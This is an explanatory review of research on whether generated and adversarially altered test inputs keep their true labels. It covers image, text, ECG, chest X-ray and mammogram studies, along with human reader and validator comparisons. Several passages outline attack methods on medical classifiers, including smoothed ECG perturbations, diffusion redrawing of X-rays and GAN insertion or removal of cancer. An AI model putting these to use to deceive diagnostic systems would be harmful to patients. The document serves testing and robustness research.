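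DLFuzz's 50 percent on house numbers is odd, because faint noise shouldn't turn one digit into another. People probably misread the originals too, since these are tiny and often include part of a neighbouring digit. Asking people to read the originals would show whether they do. The house numbers also caused the most disagreement, and the researchers discarded about a quarter of them. If those images count as invalid, the share of valid house numbers falls from 81 to 59 percent.

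On digits, pixel changes kept the label more reliably than latent changes, but they explore little because they stay close to existing images. Riccio and Tonella suggest combining the two by using a generative model to make new images, checking them, and then searching for errors with faint pixel changes.

### When can a crowd worker replace an expert?

Riccio and Tonella define a valid input as one that "human domain experts" can recognise, but they recruited their assessors on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The substitution is harmless for these tasks because anyone who can read can recognise digits, and nearly everyone can recognise a pizza. It would have been riskier if the assessors had needed to identify one of ImageNet's many dog breeds.

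*Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) shows where software fails to stand in for people. The researchers worked with SmartInside AI, whose software detects defects in power-grid equipment such as insulators. The company had 847 power-grid photographs from South Korea and wanted to know how well its software would work in Canadian weather, so it used an image-editing model to add rain, fog and snow at three strengths each, producing 7,623 altered images.

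Two labellers without expertise in power equipment trained for about three hours, then rejected images with missing parts, heavy distortion or invented objects. They agreed on most images, but they could not tell whether the editing had added or removed a defect, such as a crack in an insulator, which would make the image invalid. The company's experts therefore rechecked every image the labellers had passed. After both checks, only 54 percent of the images in the final dataset were valid.

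This division of labour saves expert time and catches images that the labellers wrongly accepted, but it misses any that both wrongly rejected, because the experts did not review those. A specialist may be able to read a foggy picture that a layperson can't.

The same split would apply to the chest X-ray described earlier. A crowd worker can confirm that the picture shows a chest and contains no stray objects, but it takes a radiologist to say whether the collapsed lung is still visible. Crowd workers are a good substitute for experts where ordinary people know the right answer. In specialist tasks, they can remove obviously invalid inputs but can't confirm that the label still applies.

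### Better generators, same problem

Generative models have improved a lot since the ones Riccio and Tonella tested. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) compared three kinds. Variational autoencoders (VAEs) learn to compress images and rebuild them. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) learn to produce images that a second network, trained to detect fakes, classifies as real. Diffusion models start from noise and remove it step by step.

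All three models used the same evolutionary search. It scored each candidate image by the classifier's confidence in the expected label minus its highest confidence in any other label, and stopped when the score fell below zero, which meant the classifier had changed its answer. Each model started with 100 seeds per task, but the search could use only those the classifier got right. In total, 364 people judged the resulting images, with two people judging each image.

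The table shows results for the larger of two step sizes. Each cell gives the number of apparent errors, then how many of those images people accepted as valid, then how many of the valid ones kept their label. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles.

| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99 → 73 → 36 | 96 → 67 → 42 | 87 → 35 → 12 |
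| House numbers | 66 → 26 → 8 | 83 → 30 → 15 | 95 → 22 → 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39 → 12 → 4 | 69 → 22 → 5 | 87 → 54 → 37 |
| Teddy bears | 14 → 14 → 9 | 85 → 71 → 23 | 87 → 82 → 46 |
| Pizza | 25 → 20 → 15 | 99 → 86 → 44 | 73 → 73 → 63 |

The search found 1,104 apparent errors in total, of which 363 passed both checks. A developer who counted every changed answer as a fault would have reported about three times the number of real faults.

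The diffusion model did best on photographs. On CIFAR-10 it produced 37 usable tests to the GAN's 5, about seven times as many. The paper's text gives the figure as up to 32 times, but its own counts don't support that. The model did badly on handwritten digits, perhaps because it had first learned from colour pictures. Better image quality also doesn't guarantee that an image still shows the intended object. People accepted 82 of the diffusion model's 87 teddy bear images, but only 46 of those still showed a teddy bear.

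The search's step size poorly predicted whether the original label would still apply. With larger steps, the number of usable tests from the diffusion model rose from 39 to 46 on teddy bears but fell from 15 to 4 on house numbers.

Filtering the images by distance doesn't solve the problem either. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, discarded images that failed limits on SSIM and $L_2$ distance before showing the rest to people. For handwritten digits, people still accepted only 11 of 25. The researchers then pulled each latent vector $w$ towards the average vector $\bar w$:

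$$w' = \bar w + \psi\,(w - \bar w) .$$

Lower values of $\psi$ give more typical images. At $\psi = 0.6$, people accepted 20 of 25 digits, although the accepted digits became more alike. On CIFAR-10, people never accepted more than 17 of 25 images from the same method. With 25 images per setting, only large differences are meaningful.

The share of images judged valid also depends on what researchers ask. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) asks people separately whether an image preserves its label and whether it looks realistic, and counts how often they are unsure. Riccio and Tonella did not ask about realism, so a recognisable but unrealistic image would have counted as valid.

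### Why reconstruction error is a poor judge

Checking every image by hand is slow, so testers would like software to do it. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, lists the distance measures $L_p$ norms and FID among the automated checks, alongside manual inspection. Riccio and Tonella tested two validators that instead measure how well a VAE can rebuild an image.

A VAE has an encoder $E$, which compresses an image $x$ into a short list of numbers, and a decoder $D$, which rebuilds the image from them. Researchers train it on the same images as the classifier, so it should rebuild familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. In its simplest form, the validator computes

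$$r(x) = \|x - D(E(x))\|^2$$

and accepts the image if $r(x)$ is below a threshold.

The two validators set the threshold differently. SelfOracle fits a statistical distribution to the errors on ordinary training images and picks a threshold that almost none of those errors would exceed. DAIV, which *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) introduced, also needs a set of certainly invalid images, and picks the threshold that best separates the two sets. For house numbers, the invalid set was CIFAR-10. DAIV's score also accounts for the decoder's uncertainty about each pixel.

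On average, the validators accepted 84 percent of the generated images and agreed with people 78 percent of the time. Riccio and Tonella call this a good match, but a program that accepted every image would have agreed with people 88 percent of the time, averaged in the same way, because people accepted most of the images.

The two validators, DAIV and SelfOracle, missed most of the images that people rejected as invalid. People rejected 25 of the digit and pizza images, and neither validator caught any of them. People also rejected 70 house numbers, of which DAIV caught 40 and SelfOracle 29. Most of the ones they caught were generated by DeepJanus, whose house numbers were black and white, unlike the colour training images. The validators rejected nearly all of DeepJanus's house numbers, including 46 that people could read.

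Reconstruction error can lead a validator to reject complex images that people can read and accept simple ones that they can't. Handwritten digits in the training data always have a plain black background, so the VAE rebuilds any other background badly. SelfOracle rejected 60 of the 75 DeepXplore digits that people could read and accepted all 18 that they couldn't. Some of the unreadable images were almost entirely black or white, which probably made them easy to rebuild.

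ImageNet has the reverse problem, because its photographs contain so many textures and edges that the VAE learned to reconstruct almost anything, including Sinvad's meaningless patchworks of realistic detail. Both validators accepted every pizza image. Using photographs of celebrities' faces as DAIV's invalid set for this task didn't help, because the VAE could reconstruct many of those too.

Even a perfect measure of familiarity would miss changes of label. If a 5 turns into a well-formed 1, the VAE can easily rebuild the 1, and $r(x)$ does not depend on the label. Maryam and colleagues left automated validators out of their 2024 comparison partly for this reason.

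### Training a validator on people's answers

In *DEEPNAQQAL* (2026), Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues trained a validator directly on human verdicts. They took a network already trained to recognise objects in photographs, kept most of it fixed, and trained a new final part to answer "valid" or "invalid". The examples were Riccio and Tonella's images with the crowd workers' answers, plus a larger set of pizza images that 96 more people had judged.

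A VAE flags anything unfamiliar as suspect because it is trained only on ordinary images. DeepNaqqal's training data includes images that people judged valid and images they judged invalid, so it can learn that faint noise behind a digit doesn't matter to people but an unreadable smear does.

The table shows how often each validator's judgments matched people's on images held back from training. DeepSVDD measures how far an image's features lie from those of typical training images. GPT-5.1, a general-purpose model that newer ones have since replaced, received only the image and a written description of validity. The top row comes from the counts in Riccio and Tonella's study, which used a smaller set of pizza images.

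| Validator | Handwritten digits | House numbers | Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | about 96% | about 81% | – |
| DAIV | 67.7% | 70.1% | 94.7% |
| SelfOracle | 83.4% | 75.9% | 93.9% |
| DeepSVDD | 82.6% | 79.2% | 68.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 78.2% | 75.2% | 92.2% |
| DeepNaqqal | 98.0% | 85.9% | 96.1% |

DeepNaqqal was the only validator that did better than accepting every input as valid on digits and house numbers. The choice of pretrained network mattered, since a version built on a smaller network scored 76.9 percent on house numbers.

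Most of this advantage disappeared when the images came from a generator not used in DeepNaqqal's training. Its average agreement was 96.0 percent on digits and 81.9 percent on house numbers, while accepting every image would have given 95.9 and 80.9 percent. On unseen generators for pizza, DAIV was slightly ahead, at 93.9 percent to 92.9. When the researchers trained and tested DeepNaqqal on the same generator, its average on house numbers rose to 90 percent.

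A tester with a new generator should therefore expect to collect new human verdicts, though perhaps not many. When DeepNaqqal was trained on a tenth of the data, a few dozen verdicts, its agreement with people fell by at most 3.3 percentage points. But it judges only validity, so someone has to check each input's label separately. It also learns to imitate crowd workers, so a version for X-rays would need radiologists to supply the examples.

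### Asking a person when the software is unsure

Ghobari and colleagues kept a person in the validation process. Their validator, HiL-TV, compares each altered image with its original using 13 measures, including PSNR, SSIM and VAE reconstruction error. A small classifier, trained on pairs that people have already judged, then uses those measures to decide whether the altered image is valid.

The program accepts the classifier's high-confidence verdicts. When only doubtful pairs remain, a person judges a batch of them, the classifier retrains with the new answers, and the process repeats until every pair has a verdict.

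On the power-grid images, HiL-TV reached 96 percent accuracy when a simulated reviewer judged 19.5 percent of the pairs, and 99 percent when the reviewer judged 43 percent. These figures include the pairs the reviewer judged, which automatically count as correct. Without them, the software's accuracy in the first case was about 95 percent, a strong result given that accepting every pair would have been right only 54 percent of the time. The reviewer's judgments came from a set of stored answers, so the test assumes a person who never gets tired or makes a mistake.

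No single measure would have been enough. The best one, which compares features from a pretrained network, had a correlation of 0.78 with validity, while SSIM had 0.54 and VAE reconstruction error had 0.02. Ghobari and colleagues think the last correlation is so low probably because they did not adapt the VAE's design to these images.

The method worked less well on small CIFAR-10 photographs, where people had judged each picture in at most 200 milliseconds. No measure had a correlation stronger than 0.28, positive or negative, and the method reached 96 percent accuracy only when a person judged almost half the pairs.

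HiL-TV has an advantage over the other validators because it always has the original image for comparison. It may still miss the defects that made experts necessary, because a crack, like the nodule in the chest film, covers few pixels, and many of the 13 measures compare whole images. The overall accuracy doesn't show how often the software caught the images that only the experts had rejected.

### Altered text

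Attacks on text classifiers usually swap words until the classifier changes its answer. The papers that introduced nine such attacks used at most six human judges each, and two used none. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) tested all nine with 378 people. The texts were English reviews of films and services, at most 50 words long, which the classifiers labelled as positive or negative.

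Participants gave altered reviews their original label 72 percent of the time. Even unaltered reviews got their original label only 89 percent of the time, so the attacks account for about 17 of the 28 percentage points of failures. The BAE and CLARE attacks preserved the label in only 55 percent of cases, barely better than chance. Four other attacks preserved it in 84 to 88 percent of cases, which is not significantly different from the rate for unaltered reviews.

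People also suspected that a computer had changed 60 percent of the altered reviews, compared with 21 percent of the originals. They found 45 percent of the changed words in the reviews they suspected, and 52 percent in a separate test where they knew how many words had changed. When they saw both versions, they said 41 percent of the altered reviews contained new grammatical errors. They rated how well the meaning had survived at 2.1 on a scale from 1 to 4, where 2 meant "somehow".

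An attack that is good at keeping a review's label isn't necessarily good at making the review sound natural. The Kuleshov attack kept the label in 87 percent of cases, but people found 64 percent of its reviews suspicious. They found only 51 percent of BAE's reviews suspicious, although BAE was one of the two worst attacks at keeping the label.

Dyrmishi and colleagues report that people were less suspicious of reviews in which they saw grammatical errors, but this finding looks doubtful. The questionnaire asked whether the text respected the rules of grammar, so "yes" meant that it had no errors. If someone reversed the answers during the analysis, people were in fact more suspicious of reviews in which they saw errors, as expected. A reversal would also explain why the attack with the fewest reported errors was the one that people said added the most errors when they saw both versions.

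As with images, the size of the change did not reliably predict the label people chose. Changing a single word can turn praise into a complaint, and the number of altered words had no measurable effect on whether people kept the original label. However, people found reviews with more altered words more suspicious and less clear.

Dyrmishi and colleagues limit their criticism of these attacks to systems where people read the text. A shop that averages review scores automatically could still be vulnerable to awkward sentences if nobody reads the reviews.

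## When a diagnostic model changes its answer, does the clinician change too?

Only a trained reader can judge whether an altered heart tracing still shows the same rhythm, whereas anyone can judge whether a review is positive. Few studies of diagnostic models have asked clinicians to make this kind of judgment, and most of those asked between one and three clinicians. Their judgment is needed to establish whether an attack found a fault, because a model may be right to change its answer when the clinician does too.

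### Heart tracings

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's voltage over time. In *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2019) attacked a neural network that sorts short ECGs into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke), other rhythms and noise. The network had won a 2017 competition on this task and classified 88 percent of test ECGs correctly.

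Ordinary projected gradient descent gave the tracings square corners, which a heart does not produce. Each step moves every voltage reading up or down by the same amount, so neighbouring readings can move in opposite directions. These changes look like faint grain in a photograph but like a row of small steps on a tracing.

Han and colleagues fixed this by building smoothing into the search. The altered tracing is

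$$x'(\theta) = x + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \theta * K_i ,$$

where $\theta$ is a raw perturbation, $*$ stands for convolution, and each $K_i$ is a bell-shaped set of weights between 5 and 19 readings wide. Convolution replaces each value in $\theta$ with a weighted average of its neighbours, which rounds off the corners. The algorithm adjusts $\theta$ to increase the network's loss on the smoothed result. Smoothing a finished perturbation might have undone the attack, but this search optimises the part that is left after smoothing.

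The smoothed attack made the network misclassify 74 percent of the test tracings it had got right. For atrial fibrillation, the researchers allowed only the more dangerous error, a reading of "normal". They also made 1,000 versions of one altered tracing by adding random noise and smoothing it again, and the network misread all of them, so these failures weren't isolated.

Two clinicians, a board-certified medical specialist and a specialist in the heart's electrical activity, then judged whether the original and altered tracings in each of 250 pairs belonged to the same class. On average they said yes for 246.5 pairs, or 98.6 percent. Nearly all of these failures therefore count as adversarial examples.

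The question was easy, though, because the clinicians compared two nearly identical lines and didn't have to name the rhythm in either. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2019) set a harder test in *ECGadv*, using data from the same competition. Three cardiologists each classified 12 original tracings shuffled with 36 altered versions, and none put an altered tracing in a different class from its original. The sample was small, but the result doesn't depend on a side-by-side comparison.

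A third of the altered tracings came from a search that limited only the $L_2$ distance, and the example that Chen and colleagues show has runs of small peaks that they call almost impossible in a real heartbeat. The cardiologists still gave all of these tracings the same diagnosis as the originals. They read the rhythm from the spacing between the tall peaks, whereas most of the changes fell in the valleys, and they thought instrument noise might have caused them. Smoothing makes a tracing more realistic, but in this test the diagnosis survived without it. (Whether clinicians notice the tampering is a separate question, which the next section covers.)

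### Steering an image generator

A diagnosis from an X-ray may depend on a faint shadow, and an X-ray has no equivalent of the tall peaks. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) attacked chest X-ray classifiers by having a diffusion model redraw each film. They wanted the changes to look like ordinary variation between films instead of added noise.

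1. The software starts from the prompt "chest X-ray image of *t* pathology", where *t* is an invented word with no fixed meaning. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of numbers.
2. An image encoder compresses the real film, and the software adds noise to the compressed version. The diffusion model removes the noise, guided by the numbers from the prompt, and a decoder turns the result back into a film.
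3. The classifier scores the new film.
4. The algorithm adjusts the text encoder so that the next film pushes the classifier further towards a wrong answer, then repeats the process. The diffusion model and the classifier stay fixed throughout.
5. Of the films that fool the classifier, the software keeps the one closest to the original by $L_2$ distance.

Pal and colleagues tried this on two tasks. In the binary task, the classifier classified films by whether they showed atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. In the multi-disease task, it scored 15 categories, and an attack succeeded only if the classifier missed every disease originally present. A second term in the multi-disease search penalised visible differences from the original film.

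They compared their attack with FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen film with the disease higher than a randomly chosen film without it. A perfect classifier has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

| Task and network | No attack | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | Diffusion |
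|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis, DenseNet | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Atelectasis, ResNet | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Atelectasis, EfficientNet | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Multi-disease, DenseNet | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Multi-disease, ResNet | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Multi-disease, EfficientNet | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.44 |

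The diffusion attack did the most damage in every row, but the comparison probably overstates its advantage. PGD is a stronger version of FGSM, yet it did less damage than FGSM in three of the six rows and barely affected ResNet on atelectasis, which suggests the pixel attacks were poorly tuned. The diffusion attack also failed on many films. Its AUROC in the binary task was 0.39, and it would have been 0 if the attack had flipped every answer.

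The diffusion films also had the best similarity scores, averaged over both tasks.

| Attack | SSIM (higher is closer) | LPIPS (lower is closer) | FID (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.52 | 0.81 | 146 |
| PGD | 0.81 | 0.61 | 86 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.85 | 0.24 | 63 |
| Diffusion | 0.91 | 0.17 | 51 |

### When the reading changes too

A clinician then assessed the diffusion films. The diagnosis stayed the same for 95.9 percent of the atelectasis films but only 73.8 percent of the multi-disease films, so about a quarter of the multi-disease films counted as successes may not be adversarial examples.

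The similarity scores did not indicate this. The diffusion attack scored best on all three measures, and because the scores average the two tasks together, they can't show whether the multi-disease films scored worse.

The design of the attack makes such changes likely. The attack puts an invented word where the name of a disease would normally go in a prompt to an image generator. One easy way to stop a classifier from reporting a disease is to draw less of it, and the search allows this. Such changes are more likely in the multi-disease task, where the attack has to remove every original disease from the classifier's answer.

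Part of the gap has a less worrying explanation. A film with several possible findings gives the reader more chances to change an answer. If a reader kept each answer 95.9 percent of the time, independently of the others, they would keep all seven answers on a film with seven possible findings only 75 percent of the time. Clinicians also sometimes change their minds about an unaltered film, and Pal and colleagues had no repeat readings of unaltered films to measure how often this happens.

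The assessment also relied on a single clinician, and Pal and colleagues do not report how many films that person read. The 73.8 percent figure appears only in the abstract, while the results section gives 95.9 percent without naming the task. The clinician assessed only the diffusion films. FGSM films look much noisier, but they may still support the same diagnosis, as the odd-looking ECGs did. The study therefore can't show that the diffusion attack preserves the diagnosis better than the attacks that scored lower on similarity.

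Changed diagnoses also affect the proposed defence, in which Pal and colleagues retrained a classifier on a mixture of unaltered and attacked films, keeping each attacked film's original label. This raised the AUROC under the diffusion attack from 0.44 to at most 0.54. But if a quarter of the attacked films no longer match their labels, the retraining teaches the classifier to report diseases that aren't visible. The hardened digit models described earlier came to ignore changes that mattered to people in the same way.

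### Blurring mammograms for radiologists and networks alike

In *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) removed the same information from the images given to clinicians and models, then measured whose diagnoses got worse, rather than searching for failures and then consulting a clinician.

The study used 720 breast-screening exams and nine levels of blur, from none to severe. Fine detail in an image corresponds to high spatial frequencies and broad shapes to low ones. The blur multiplies the component at frequency $D$ by $\exp(-D^2/2D_0^2)$, so a lower cutoff $D_0$ removes more fine detail. Each of ten radiologists read every exam once, at a randomly chosen level of blur, and judged whether each breast contained a malignant lesion. Five trained networks read every exam at all nine levels.

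Because each radiologist saw an exam at only one level, the researchers used a statistical model to separate the effect of the blur from everything else. The probability that reader $r$ calls case $n$ malignant at blur level $s$ is

$$\sigma(b_g + \mu_n + \gamma_{s,g} + \nu_{r,g}) ,$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The term $b_g$ is the baseline for lesions of type $g$, $\mu_n$ covers the peculiarities of the case, and $\nu_{r,g}$ covers the habits of the reader. That leaves $\gamma_{s,g}$ as the effect of the blur on that type of lesion.

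The effect of blurring depended on the type of lesion. Both the radiologists and the networks did worse on blurred microcalcifications, which are tiny specks of calcium. If a network misses a speck in a blurred image, that is not clearly a mistake, because the radiologists could no longer find it reliably either. Soft tissue lesions, such as masses, are larger. Blurring them had almost no effect on how radiologists read them, but it made the networks less confident and worse at separating malignant cases from the rest. On these lesions, the networks relied on fine detail that the radiologists did not use.

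To find out where that detail was, seven radiologists marked as many as three suspicious regions per image in 120 of the exams. Blurring only the area outside those regions harmed the networks' reading of soft tissue lesions about as much as blurring the whole image did. Much of the detail the networks relied on was therefore in places the radiologists had not marked as suspicious.

The networks didn't need the detail lost to blurring to classify soft tissue cases, either. When Makino and colleagues trained and tested new networks on blurred images, they separated malignant from non-malignant soft tissue cases about as well as networks trained and tested on sharp images. For microcalcifications, retraining helped only slightly, because the blur had removed information that the diagnosis requires.

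Grouping the lesions together would have hidden all this, because radiologists and networks seemed about equally sensitive to blur when both types were combined. An average figure for label preservation, such as the one for Pal's multi-disease films, could similarly hide that one disease's label almost always survives the attack while another's rarely does.

Ten radiologists is a large panel for this field, but only 62 of the 1,440 breasts were malignant, and only 30 cases were malignant soft tissue lesions. With nine blur levels, the panel made only about 33 readings of such lesions per level, so a modest effect on radiologists could have gone unnoticed. Makino and colleagues chose blur because it removes a well-defined kind of information, not to make the networks fail, so it was not an attack. They note, though, that mammograms do blur in practice when a patient or the machine moves.

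### Edits that are meant to fix the right answer

Researchers can also use software to add or remove a specific finding in a scan, so that they know what a good model should report. They call the edited scans counterfactual images because they show how the same patient's scan might look if one thing were different. The method depends on the software making only the requested change, which someone has to check.

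In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) built a tool that adds a finding to a normal chest X-ray from a short text prompt. They edited 100 films with eight prompts each. Two readers, who did not know the prompts, each assessed 400 of the 800 edited films. The results section describes the readers as a radiology resident and a board-certified radiologist, but the methods section says both were board-certified. The readers judged 93 percent of the films realistic. That figure is probably optimistic, as Cooke and colleagues acknowledge, because the readers saw no real films for comparison.

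For six of the eight findings, the readers saw what the prompt had asked for in 89 to 99 percent of films. The rates were 76 percent for emphysema and 70 percent for lung nodules, and the two readers' results were inconsistent, so the researchers dropped both findings. Without the readers' check, about a quarter of the emphysema films and 30 percent of the nodule films would have been mislabeled.

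The readers also found abnormalities that the researchers had not asked the tool to add. An enlarged heart appeared in 92 percent of the films with added fluid in the lungs, which makes medical sense because heart failure often causes both. But it also appeared in 35 to 50 percent of films for each of the other findings. Cooke and colleagues used the films to look for shortcuts, where a model takes one disease as a sign of another. If a model reports an enlarged heart after the tool has added a hernia, it may be using a shortcut, or the heart in the edited film may really look enlarged. The researchers knew from the prompt whether the hernia should be there, but they needed readers to assess the rest of the film, so they used the readers' rates as the reference.

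*Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (Afaq and Raza, 2026) describes a later editing method that limits such side effects by copying back the original pixels outside the edited region. Two readers checked 240 requested edits without knowing which method had made each film. They judged 93.3 percent valid, meaning that the requested change was there, nothing else had changed and the image quality was acceptable. A simpler version that relied on the copying alone reached 91.7 percent.

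Removing a finding seems to be harder. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) erased lesions from colonoscopy images, X-rays, ultrasound images and brain scans using an inpainting tool, which fills a selected area with plausible surroundings. They then asked nine commercial vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, whether the finding was present. The models still reported it in 41 to 62 percent of 219 edited images. None of them reported a finding when the image was plain grey, so their answers weren't based on the question alone.

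If the lesions are really gone, these are the errors that Tramèr and colleagues described, in which the model keeps its answer although the right one has changed. But a radiologist and a gastroenterologist, who didn't know which images had been edited, still saw the finding in 16 of 36 erased images. They also reported a finding in 5 of 36 unedited images that were supposed to have none, so some of the 16 may be ordinary false alarms. The rest suggest that the tool left behind part of the lesion or its side effects. The erasures failed the strict criterion that the study had set for accepting them.

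The specialists' readings let us separate the models' errors from the tool's. On the 20 erased images in which the specialist did not see the finding, the models reported it 43 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent on the other 16. So the models do report findings that are no longer there, but the rate across all 36 images overstates how often. With only 20 images, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 32 to 56 percent. These are interim results, and the gastroenterologist is one of the paper's authors.

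Instead of editing a film, researchers can swap in a real one from another patient. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, keeping the question the same but using a film with the opposite label. Four systems that did use the image changed only 48 to 60 percent of their previously correct answers. One model answered "yes" to everything.

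A swapped film is realistic, and its label doesn't depend on an editing tool. But everything else about the patient changes too, so the test can't isolate the finding. The labels are also imperfect because they come from written radiology reports. In a reader study on 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86 and 82 percent against these labels, while the systems scored 50 to 73 percent.

Banerjee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Trick-or-Treat*, kept the image in question unchanged and altered what came with it. They paired each of 40 real chest X-rays with two synthetic photographs of patients, one showing a sign of the same disease and the other showing something similar but unrelated. For example, an X-ray that suggested chickenpox pneumonia was paired with one photograph of chickenpox blisters and one of ordinary acne. Three leading models described each photograph twice, once alone and once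 with the X-ray.

With the unrelated photographs, adding the X-ray made the models report more signs of disease that weren't there. The share of photographs with such a false sign rose from 37.5 to 57.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra, from 25 to 45 percent for Claude Fable 5.1, and from 35 to 45 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. Gemini's increase, four photographs out of 40, could be chance. GPT-6 Astra correctly described a harmless birthmark when given the photograph alone, but called it bruising when also given an X-ray that suggested an injury.

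The photograph is the same both times, so its correct label can't have changed. The error rates for photographs alone are less certain, because they depend on whether each synthetic picture shows what its caption says. One to three board-certified physicians approved each case, but they checked the pictures against the intended findings rather than describing them without knowing those findings. Another language model then compared the models' answers with the captions. Banerjee and colleagues did not ask any physicians to do the models' task, so we don't know how often a doctor who had just seen the X-ray would also mistake the birthmark for a bruise.

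## Can clinicians tell that an image has been altered?

Spotting tampering is a different skill from diagnosis, so researchers have to test it separately. A clinician can notice that an image looks odd and still read it correctly, as the cardiologists did with the altered heart tracings. If someone edits a scan smoothly enough, a clinician may also suspect nothing and diagnose a disease the patient doesn't have.

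### Adding and removing cancer in mammograms

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, tested a diagnostic model and five human readers on altered mammograms. They collected 4,346 images from 1,284 women, 366 of whom had biopsy-confirmed cancer, and trained a network to recognise the images with cancer. They then trained two GANs, one to insert cancerous tissue into images and the other to remove it.

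The diagnostic network classified 363 of 438 test images correctly. When those 363 were altered, it misdiagnosed the patient on 251, or 69 percent. Removing cancer caused errors on 42 of 44 images, and inserting cancer caused errors on 209 of 319. Even on the unaltered images, the network had missed 30 of the 74 real cancers, and this bias towards "no cancer" probably made removal easier.

The human readers were four radiologists with 7 to 14 years' experience in breast imaging and one trainee with less than a year. They marked each image as real, not real or "unsure", and did not give a diagnosis. The study had five sessions:

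1. The readers looked at 100 images that they knew were real, to get used to the reduced resolution.
2. They judged another 100 real images without knowing that all of them were real.
3. They judged 436 images, about half of them altered.
4. For training, they studied 100 originals, each beside its altered version and a picture of the difference.
5. They judged 440 new images, again about half of them altered.

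In Session 2, three of the five readers accepted only 53 to 60 percent of the images as real, although none were fake. In Session 3, the readers detected between 29 and 71 percent of the fakes.

### Separating skill from suspicion

A reader can catch more fakes simply by being more suspicious, and someone who calls every image fake will catch them all. Signal detection theory separates this readiness to say "fake" from the ability to tell fakes from real images. It assumes that every image arouses some level of suspicion in the reader. The levels follow two bell curves of equal width, one for real images and one for fakes, and the reader says "fake" whenever the level passes a personal threshold. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is called $d'$ ("d-prime"):

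$$d' = z(H) - z(F) ,$$

where $H$ is the share of fakes that the reader calls fake, $F$ is the share of real images that the reader calls fake, and $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Someone who is guessing has a $d'$ of 0. With a well-placed threshold and equal numbers of real and fake images, a $d'$ of 1 means 69 percent correct answers, and a $d'$ of 2 means 84 percent.

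In Session 3, Reader 2 caught 51 percent of the fakes and accepted 65 percent of the real images, so $F$ is 35 percent and $d' = 0.03 - (-0.39) \approx 0.4$. Reader 1 caught 29 percent of the fakes but accepted 94 percent of the real images, which gives $d' = -0.55 - (-1.55) = 1.0$. Reader 4 caught 71 percent and also accepted 94 percent, for a $d'$ of about 2.1.

Reader 1 had the lowest detection rate of the five, but she was much better than Reader 2 at telling real images from fake ones. Her $d'$ implies that she would have detected about 73 percent of the fakes if she had called real images fake as often as Reader 2 did.

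The table gives the published rates for the sessions before and after training, with the $d'$ that follows from them.

| Reader (years' experience) | Session 3: fakes caught / real accepted | $d'$ | Session 5: fakes caught / real accepted | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (14) | 29% / 94% | 1.0 | 30% / 85% | 0.5 |
| 2 (13) | 51% / 65% | 0.4 | 65% / 49% | 0.4 |
| 3 (12) | 35% / 100% | about 2.2 | 51% / 97% | 1.9 |
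| 4 (7) | 71% / 94% | 2.1 | 70% / 95% | 2.2 |
| 5 (under 1) | 44% / 61% | 0.1 | 27% / 65% | −0.2 |

Reader 3 caught half as many fakes as Reader 4 but may have been just as good at telling fakes from real images, because she mistook only one of the 215 real images for a fake. Her $d'$ was probably around 2 or higher, but a more precise estimate would depend heavily on that one image.

All these $d'$ values are approximate because the published rates count only correct answers. A real image that a reader didn't mark "real" may have been marked "fake" or "unsure", and the calculation treats both as "fake". This usually matters little because readers rarely chose "unsure", but Reader 1 was unsure about 6 percent of the images in Session 5. If all of those images were real, her $d'$ was about 1.3 instead of 0.5, so it is unclear whether training made her worse.

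Zhou and colleagues conclude that training showed promise because two readers caught significantly more fakes afterwards. Reader 2 only became more suspicious. She caught 14 percentage points more of the fakes but rejected 16 points more of the real images, and her $d'$ did not improve. Reader 3 caught 16 points more of the fakes while still accepting nearly every real image, though her $d'$ does not show that she became better at telling them apart. Reader 4 hardly changed. Reader 5 caught fewer fakes than before, and her results in both sessions are consistent with guessing.

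The detection rate is just as misleading about image quality. Readers 1 and 2 also judged smaller versions of the images, at 1,024 by 832 pixels instead of 1,728 by 1,408, and both found the smaller fakes easier to tell from real images. Reader 1's $d'$ was about 1.8 for the smaller images and 1.0 for the larger ones. Reader 2's $d'$ was 0.9 for the smaller images and 0.4 for the larger ones, even though she caught only 31 percent of the smaller fakes in Session 3, compared with 51 percent of the larger ones. Her $d'$ was higher for the smaller images because she also accepted 92 percent of the real ones.

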